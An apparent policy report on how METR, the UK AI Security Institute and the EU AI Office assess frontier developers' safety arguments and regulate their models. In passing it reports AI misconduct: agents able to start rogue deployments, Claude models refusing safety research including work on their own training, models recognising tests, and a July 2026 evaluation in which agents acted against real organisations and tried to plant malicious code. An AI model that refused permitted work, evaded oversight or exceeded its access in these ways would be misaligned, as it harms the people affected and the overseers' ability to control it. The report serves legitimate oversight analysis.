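METR sent Anthropic a draft of its criticisms on 25 February and received a revised report six days later. It published a review of each version, so readers can see what the criticism changed. The first review lists eight significant and fifteen minor issues. In the second, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, about a third of the total. It also raised two grades for the first claim, changing its rating of the analysis from having significant issues to "sufficient" and moving from "mostly agree" to "agree". No other grades changed.

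Anthropic's fixes were mostly to its wording and reasoning. METR dropped, for example, its objection that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main source of bad goals, when earlier stages of training might also produce them. Elsewhere, Anthropic had stated a conclusion without explaining it or had conflated two claims. Both major objections remained because answering them would have required new experiments and a better way to measure ability. A government office that tracked progress by the number of comments resolved would have overestimated how much stronger the case had become.

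### The survey of 16 employees

The survey was more important in Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026. One section covers the danger that AI will automate research and development, which could speed up work on weapons or on AI itself. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe by this route was very low, reasoning that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research and that AI research is a good early proxy for other fields. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey because most of its tests had become too easy to show any limit on the model's ability.

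For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review of the report and results from its monitoring for faster progress. METR also learned in correspondence how staff were using the model and what mistakes it made.

The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic's report stated that none of the participants believed it met the threshold. But Anthropic's system card, a public document describing the model and its tests, showed that five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted these five individually, and METR wrote in its March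 review that all five had changed their answers. While working on its next review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. Anyone could have found the five original answers by reading the system card, but even METR had not noticed the missing answer when it first looked at the survey.

The answer options were a more serious problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%, so the answers could not support an estimate of "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a percentage. It considered the small sample a minor issue. Even if the 16 employees had been chosen at random and all had said no, up to about 17% (at 95% confidence) of their colleagues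 could have disagreed.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low estimates. The survey's title named the threshold that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the table with the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure in those conversations, but it had seen only summaries of them. After running its own randomised trials on programmers, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

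Two further objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. First, progress might speed up enormously without research being fully automated, if AI did all the engineering and ran every experiment while people only chose the direction of research. Second, Anthropic had given no argument that AI research would become automatable before dangerous fields such as biology. METR thought this order likely but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in those fields. A government reviewer would need to find that expertise elsewhere.

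METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating an important field. The review's summary table has one column for the quality of the analysis and another for whether METR accepts the claim. An official who read only the second column would see "Agree" and not learn that METR found the report's own evidence insufficient. METR accepted the main conclusion in all three reviews, but it thought that this report, unlike the pilot report, did not support that conclusion.

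METR again published two versions, and this time the second took into account edits it expected Anthropic to make. METR assumed that Anthropic would mention the missing answer and insert "modest" before "scaffolding" (the software around the model), so it dropped one significant and one minor issue. Fixing the survey's other problems would have required a new one. The reviews appeared on 8 May and did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model on which Anthropic had already published a risk report.

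### Conclusions that depended on private evidence

METR tries to mark the places where confidential information affected its view. The main cases are below.

| Subject | What Anthropic shared privately | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the pilot report covers Opus 4.1 | Details of how it differs from Opus 4 | Agreed that it does |
| Training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning | A corrected answer, after questions | More doubt that hidden goals would show |
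| Changes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Details of scale and training | Less trust in Opus 4.5's behaviour as evidence about Opus 4.6 |
| A test of whether Opus 4.6 can do suspicious side tasks unnoticed | The experiments had faults, and the true score was probably lower | Slightly less worry about this ability, slightly more about Anthropic's other experiments |
| A scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power | The scan had failed on 4% of tasks, which staff then checked briefly | Downgraded an objection from significant to minor |
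| Opus 4.6 refusing safety research less often | The cause of the change | Withdrew an objection |
| The survey of 16 employees | One person had never answered the key question | Added a significant objection |

The private evidence helped Anthropic in three of these cases and hurt it in three, with the side-task test doing both. Officials therefore shouldn't assume either that withheld material would support the developer or that the developer is withholding it because it wouldn't. The public also has to trust METR on some of these points. For example, the cause of the drop in refusals is still confidential.

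Private evidence mattered less for METR's overall verdicts than for assessing individual claims and finding mistakes that Anthropic had not noticed. METR reports that the redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report did not greatly influence its conclusions. For the section on automated research, it counted the correspondence as meaningful additional evidence but still needed evidence from outside the company. Much of the evidence that persuaded it, including the model's record in public use, was available to anyone. METR also had no right to go through Anthropic's records and relied mostly on Anthropic's description of them, so its work was closer to a well-informed critique than to an audit.

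### METR's own assessment of four companies

In each of these reviews, METR examined the pathways and claims that Anthropic had chosen. METR chose the question itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), asking whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI.

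METR tested the models and combined the results with information from the companies and public sources. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

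In the same weeks, METR agreed with Anthropic that a persistent rogue deployment by Opus 4.6 added little to the expected risk of catastrophe. The two findings are compatible because one is about how much a single model adds to the risk of catastrophe, and the other is about whether the strongest internal models at four companies could start a small rogue deployment. But a government that had read only the reviews would not have learned that small rogue deployments were already plausible, because Anthropic's report did not cover that question. A reviewer can criticise a developer's list of dangers, as METR did, and still spend most of its time on that list. To choose its own question, METR needed access to the models and staff who could test them, as well as the documents.

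### Who controls access and publication

Anthropic gave all of this access voluntarily. It chose METR as its reviewer, shared material under a nondisclosure agreement and read each review before publication. For the pilot, the informal understanding was that Anthropic would check only for confidential information, and it made no changes. For both 2026 reviews, it also had a general right to veto publication. METR reworded its description of one minor issue in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about the model's training, and says it wants future agreements without a veto. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it had not been published.

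METR agreed to different terms for the Frontier Risk Report. No company had the right to approve the public report, but each could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR noted a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions.

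METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but these choices all favour the companies, so the public report is probably somewhat more favourable to them than the evidence METR saw.

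METR published its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate even though Anthropic could have vetoed it, which is some evidence that METR kept its independence. But that review still accepted Anthropic's conclusion. METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic, under such an agreement, that a risk the company calls very low is high, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would then allow publication or invite METR back. A public body with a legal right to the same material would not depend on an invitation, though it would need staff who can do this work. Governments can draw on people with that experience, and one former METR employee now advises California.

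### The August 2026 report

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, Anthropic says it aims to have credible, independent outside parties review its risk reports. The policy's planned measures include review by at least one "disinterested" outside party for models that can automate research or dramatically accelerate it.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 appears to have had no outside review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of its board, can ask for one but had not done so, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report does include a review by Claude, which had read about an incident that Anthropic redacted from the public version. Claude raised at least one concern that thezvi shares, but its review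 is no substitute for an outsider's because part of the report is about whether models like Claude could covertly undermine safety work.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Thezvi, who had only the 186 published pages, found a weakness in the argument that Anthropic would notice if its models were misbehaving. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

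The report covers Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's strongest released model and which Anthropic plans to use only internally. METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks and then months of public use without a serious incident. Model 2 will have no such record, so outsiders can learn about its behaviour only from what Anthropic publishes or through access like METR's.

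## The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government, but like METR, it can examine a model only if the developer lets it. It can't demand a model or a document, or stop a release. It has a staff of specialists who can attack frontier models themselves. Most governments have no such staff, and some have begun to copy AISI for that reason. Yet little of its published work assesses a developer's argument that a model is safe.

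### A hundred specialists on the public payroll

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has roughly 100 employees, who come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story from May 2026 reprinted in The Indian Express. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint from September, puts the technical staff alone at more than 100 and adds that many took a pay cut to join.

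AISI seems to have found enough people who will accept less than the industry pays, despite Buhl and colleagues' worry about government salaries. Xander Davies, who leads the red team that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Staff like him can go back to the industry whenever they want, so the turnover HSE warns about is a real danger for AISI.

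Mint's columnist puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or some £660,000 for each of 100 employees, so much of it must pay for things other than salaries. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is almost twice the current annual budget.

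The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If each employee cost $200,000, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computers. The centre also depends on companies' consent. In August the White House was still trying to persuade developers to submit their models to security tests, under safeguards that would probably stay voluntary, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story copied by HeadTopics, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff were recently asked to report informally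 to a White House office. Critics fear that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring it more money.

In 2024, when these institutes were new, Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes from other industries. They estimated that public bodies might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States, as they do in nuclear safety and the life sciences. AISI's staff is below that range, though Britain is also a smaller jurisdiction. The comparison overstates AISI's auditing capacity, because the estimate was for auditors and most of AISI's known work is testing and research. Reviewing three safety cases a month in the way Barrett and colleagues did would take 12 full-time people, or about an eighth of AISI's staff. AISI could do that if ministers wanted it to. At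 the same assumed cost per person, it would take nearly a quarter of the American centre's budget.

### Attacking a model and judging an argument

AISI's red team tries to get models to do what their developers have trained them to refuse. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It broke through the safeguards of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes such findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later.

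A test like this produces new evidence about a model, while critiquing a safety case means judging whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. A test result helps with the critique when it contradicts something the developer wrote. Suppose a developer writes that its model's safeguards will stop amateurs, and AISI gets past them in six hours. That looks like a defeater, but the developer can reply that AISI's staff are experts with custom software. Someone then has to check what the safety case assumed about attackers, what evidence it offered for that assumption, and whether an expert could publish a method that amateurs would copy.

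AISI came closest to testing a developer's safety argument in April 2026, when it published a study of whether models sabotage safety research. Such sabotage could weaken the work meant to catch a model's own faults, and Anthropic's reports treat it as one way a model might contribute to a catastrophe. AISI gave four frontier models the role of coding assistants inside an AI company. It used Petri, an open-source auditing tool, and added its own software to imitate how a company runs a coding agent internally. The scenarios varied the reason for the research, the type of activity, the threat of replacement and how much the model could do on its own.

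AISI found no confirmed instance of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety research. Their refusals cited objections to the direction or scope of the research, or to involvement in their own training.

An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it leaves the tester with less evidence. If a hypothetical tester runs 300 independent scenarios and sees no sabotage, the true rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. If the model refused in 100 of them, only 200 show what it does when it agrees to work, and the limit rises to 1.5%. A later model that refuses less often, as Opus 4.6 does, might also behave differently in the situations where its predecessor refused.

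The models may also have recognised the scenarios as tests. The pre-release Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell test scenarios from real use when AISI asked. A model that can do this may sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. However, none of the tested models could reliably tell AISI's simulated-company transcripts from records of real deployment. AISI lists evaluation awareness and the range of scenarios covered as limitations of the study.

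An official could compare these results with the four claims in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, although AISI tested earlier models. The results are most relevant to the claim that an assessment of the model's conduct found no evidence of dangerous goals. Such a claim is more credible when a second team finds no sabotage using its own scenarios, and one confirmed case could have refuted it. The results are less relevant to the claim that the model could not hide such goals from the assessment, since recognising a test is only the first step in hiding something from it.

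The study can't directly test the other two claims. Whether Anthropic's usual training tends to produce dangerous goals depends partly on what happened during training, and testing the finished model gives only indirect evidence about that. Whether security and monitoring would stop an ambitious attempt depends on a real company's defences, and AISI tested models in a simulated company. In the invented estimate of 1 in 10,000, a sabotage test would help estimate the first factor, the 10% chance that the agent tries to escape, but not the last factor, the monitor's miss rate.

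AISI does not appear to have published a critique of any developer's safety case or risk estimate, although it has had a research programme on safety cases since 2024. It may comment on them privately, and its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. It does give ministers its own view of the risks. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs that AISI thinks AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it is not certain. His sentence, quoted in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, contains no probability or date, both of which an official would expect in a developer's risk estimate.

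### The July 2026 incident in AISI's own tests

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

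AISI writes that the overwhelming majority of the runs went as intended, which is true of all 122 together. But nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 went wrong, or about one in five. The only other bad run used GPT-5.6 Sol and included both of that model's actions. The one-in-five rate is only a rough guide, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused things that an earlier one had left behind. Still, anyone deciding whether to run Mythos 5 under similar conditions would want to know it, and AISI published the numbers needed to work it out.

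The incident reflects badly on AISI's planning. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as testers commonly do to measure a model's full capabilities. It admits that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve by permitted means. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, as AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. A critic reading a developer's safety case would look for the same faults: an outdated assumption and a safeguard that works only if the model behaves well.

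AISI does better on candour. It found the problem itself within days, whereas Anthropic discovered its own models' intrusions only in a later review. It named its mistakes, told GitHub and others affected, began auditing past evaluations, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. AISI describes open internet access as standard in its cyber testing, but also says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Both statements may be true, but a reader would need the underlying records to tell how unusual this evaluation was.

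### Access that a developer or another government can withhold

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without first submitting it to AISI, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time AISI had lost access to an Anthropic model. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model. AISI had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

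Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until the American government had tested them. An American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said this was the policy for every new frontier model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue but conceded, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country reliant on others' technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

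A British law would solve only part of this problem. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give developers that want British customers a reason to comply. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so a British regulator would have had no release to block. A developer might also have to choose between a British legal demand and a request from its own government.

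### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 as HC 689, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Several directly concern AISI, which has no statutory right of access to models. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and developers have no duty to report incidents, so AISI can't count on hearing about them. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

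AISI might test a model and conclude that it would give criminals real help, while the developer argues in its safety case that its filters reduce the danger enough. AISI can share its results, argue and perhaps publish, which is about as much as METR can do. Unlike METR, it can also warn ministers, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the MPs found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

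The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the summary in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could order an outside check of a developer's safety claims, halt risky training runs and tests, delay or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back their claims with evidence, give evaluators meaningful access, and be reassessed after a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use.

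There are good reasons not to give AISI these powers. Developers let it test unreleased models with the filters off, and its red team helps fix the flaws it finds. If a company expected the same team to order a delay, it might share only what the law required and send every answer through its lawyers. AISI would also have to judge safeguards it had helped improve. The committee attributes AISI's work so far to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both. The July incident adds another reason, because a power to pause high-risk testing could presumably apply to AISI's own evaluations, and AISI would be a poor choice to exercise it.

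The loss of Mythos 5.1 weakens the argument from trust, since good relations did not secure that model. ControlAI, a campaign group, takes the opposite view to the committee and would make AISI an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards. The people who discover a danger could then act on it without convincing another office. Britain would also avoid splitting a small group of specialists between two bodies.

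That last point is a serious problem for the committee's plan. A regulator that receives AISI's test results and a developer's safety case has to judge both. Without specialists, it will have to accept the view of AISI or the developer, whichever it trusts more. It needs staff who understand AISI's work well enough to ask how many scenarios a test covered and how many the model refused. A dozen experienced reviewers might be enough to start with. They would spend their time on critique, which AISI does not visibly do now, so even if AISI did all the testing, the new body could add a skill the government lacks.

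The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that a new regulator for frontier AI may eventually be needed. It says the timing is debated because safety standards and the science of the risks are still immature, and it mentions interim powers for ministers as one option. Waiting is harmful if the risks grow faster than the science, but a regulator would struggle to reject a safety case before there was agreement on what makes one sufficient.

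The government has changed its position. In an earlier reply to another Commons committee, it promised to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models and to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The statutory footing was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary role, so it would not have made AISI a regulator. In November 2026 the MPs still found no legislative framework for frontier AI.

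Ministers' more recent statements leave the matter open. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from April, Narayan (2026) said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions. In August he told Reuters that he would look at regulation to force testing if it became necessary. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair on 23 September that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions.

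Burnham's statement of 30 November, twelve days after the committee's report, went a little further. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants an international agreement that lets independent experts check that developers are managing the risks, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply to the proposal for a regulator is due in mid-January 2027.

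## The EU AI Office, a regulator with legal powers and a small staff

The European Union's AI Office has most of the legal powers that AISI lacks. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model without the developer's consent, and have the model taken off the European market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has existed since 2024. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The two units that do this work have about 70 people. The office does not appear to have published a critique of any company's safety argument.

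### The framework and the model report

The Act puts extra duties on providers whose models may pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. A voluntary code explains how to meet these duties. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it, and about 1,000 participants could comment, according to Euronews (2025). Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that most leading Western developers have signed the code but Meta refused. Providers that have not signed must show another way that they comply.

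*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each signatory for two documents. The first is a safety and security framework, which describes how the company assesses risks and decides whether to accept them. In it, the company must define "risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, and list the safeguards each tier requires. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

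The second document, the model report, applies the framework to a particular model and is the closest thing in the EU's rules to a safety case. In it, the provider must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Every report covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The provider must also look for other risks. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a stronger model in less than a month.

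The office receives both documents unredacted, apart from anything a national security law protects. But the model report can arrive on the day the model goes on sale, and the provider does not have to wait for a reply. If the office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, as long as the justification arrives on time. An official who spends a month on a report will therefore usually be criticising a model that people already use.

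The duty to write a report also begins when a company releases a model, so Anthropic's internal Model 2 might never need a report. The office could still learn something about such a model, because a report on a released model must describe how its successors may differ and how the company will develop it over the next six months.

### What an official can check in the text

The table lists the main parts of a model report and separates what a careful reader could find from what would require records or tests to find.

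| Part of the report | What the text can show | What takes records or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Whether the steps follow, and whether the model's scores are below the tier in the framework | Whether the margin is wide enough |
| Conditions that would undo the justification | Obvious omissions, and conditions that have already occurred in public | Near misses known only inside the company |
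| Results and methods of all relevant evaluations | The number of tests, overlaps between them, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities | Tests that the company discarded or judged irrelevant |
| At least five random samples from each evaluation | Whether the tasks are realistic and the scoring is sensible | How common rare failures are, and whether the draw was random |
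| Safeguards and their limitations | Risks that no safeguard covers | Whether the safeguards run, and how often they fail |
| Outside evaluators' reports, and the access they had | Whether the access was enough to support their conclusions | What the company declined to show them |

An official reading a report this way would notice several of the faults that Barrett and colleagues found in Google DeepMind's safety case. A report has to describe the model versions it covers and their expected use, so the official would notice if the deployment was undefined. The official could also count how many of the safety case's eleven tests were really distinct.

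Risk estimates will be harder to criticise, because the code lets developers use words instead of numbers, such as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". If the invented developer with the sandbox and the monitor had written "unlikely" instead of 1 in 10,000, it might never have listed its three factors, and no one could have asked what the last was conditional on. Officials can still question the tiers. If a framework sets a tier at 50% on a cyberattack test and the developer reports that its model scored 46%, an official can ask how large the measurement error is and how much the score would rise with better tools.

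The five samples give an official an impression of a test but are too few to reveal rare failures reliably. If a model misbehaves in one run out of twenty, five random samples will show no misbehavior 77% of the time. Five clean samples rule out only misbehavior rates above about 45%, with 95% confidence. An official would need about 300 clean samples to lower that limit to 1%. The code lets the office ask for a "sufficiently large number", but an official has to know to ask, and someone has to read the samples.

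Officials in Brussels also have two advantages over an outside reader of a single report, neither of which requires access to a model. They hold reports from several companies on the same four risks, so they can see when one company tested something the others ignored. They can also compare each company's forecasts with what happened. If a company predicted in its framework that no model would reach the next tier before 2028 and one reached it in 2026, its other judgements about future models deserve less trust.

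### From a request for information to a recall

The office can ask for more than the documents that providers must send anyway, because Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to request documents and any other information it needs to check that a provider complies. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years so they can supply them on request. An official can use those records to start auditing the report.

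A company that ignores such a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. When METR asked Anthropic how much its training had penalised suspicious reasoning, the company's first answer was wrong, but it faced no legal consequences. The threat of a fine gives a provider a reason to check its answer before sending it, but may also lead lawyers to narrow the answer until the official learns very little from it.

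The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office has to consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which dates from July, sets the rules for such evaluations. It says that access may extend to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host it, and everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission can set a deadline and forbid restrictions that would materially impede the evaluation. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company can't watch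 what the evaluators try. On paper, this allows officials to re-run a provider's tests and stage new attacks, with better access than METR or AISI is entitled to.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, through ordinary public procurement, or directly from its scientific panel. The experts can do the testing, but the Commission still has to decide what to test, order access and act on the result.

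The AI Office may have fewer experts to choose from than it seems. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research agreed in November to assess OpenAI, and METR works with Anthropic under a nondisclosure agreement. Such contracts don't automatically exclude them, but the organisations that know most about testing frontier models learned much of it by working with the companies. The regulation also lets a provider object in writing to an expert's appointment.

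If the office finds a problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can examine the file. The office would therefore need evidence to support a suspicion that a provider's estimate of a safeguard's miss rate is too low. In an emergency, the Commission can act on less evidence and block a model's release as an interim measure if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

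### The requests of 24 August

The office first used its new powers three weeks after it received them, when it sent out requests for information. The requests most likely went out on Monday 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the office. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, but that date probably comes from the publicity that weekend. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wrote on LinkedIn then about making companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

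The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. In October, Commissioner Virkkunen said that roughly 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and roughly 20 others had received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, which reports her account, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30 companies, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's total better.

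The safety questions covered companies' safety measures, their use of outside experts to test models, and their monitoring of models after release. These are mostly questions about process, so officials can learn from the answers that a company hired an evaluator, which the Act requires for very capable models, but not whether the evaluator's results support the company's conclusion. The Commission sent guidance with its requests on how companies should conduct outside evaluations. This guidance may improve the next reports and give officials something to compare them with.

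By early November the companies had replied and the office was analysing the answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as required, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

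The code requires a provider to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. These reports describe what went wrong in each case, but an official can't calculate a failure rate without also knowing in how many runs nothing went wrong. AISI's report on its own July incident included both kinds of information. Officials could also check whether each company updated its model reports after the summer's incidents, because the code treats a serious incident or near miss as a reason to update them.

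Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. At that point, the Commission had not announced a fine or a forced evaluation of any model.

### Thirty-six people, or 71, or 145

Reports about the size of the AI Office differ mainly because they count different groups. Before enforcement began, the whole office had more than 140 employees, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit. An unnamed official later put the office's total at about 145. Many of the staff outside the safety unit do not work on model reports, since the office also promotes robotics and innovation.

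The two most relevant units, one for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance, employ 71 people in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Théophile Touzet, an AI researcher, estimates that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models. Both figures are slightly below the Commission's "over 40" and may exclude support staff or come from a different date. The Commission's figure is preferable for the unit as a whole.

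On 31 July AsiaOne reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the office. These are probably the posts in the European Commission's July call for applicants, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). If so, the Commission had not yet hired anyone for them. The call estimates about 40 openings during 2027 and says the Commission may cut or postpone them, depending on the budget. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people.

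Critics want the office to have more staff. Touzet thinks supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for all general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has asked for 200 in the two units. By comparison, AISI has roughly 100 people, though it has no laws to enforce.

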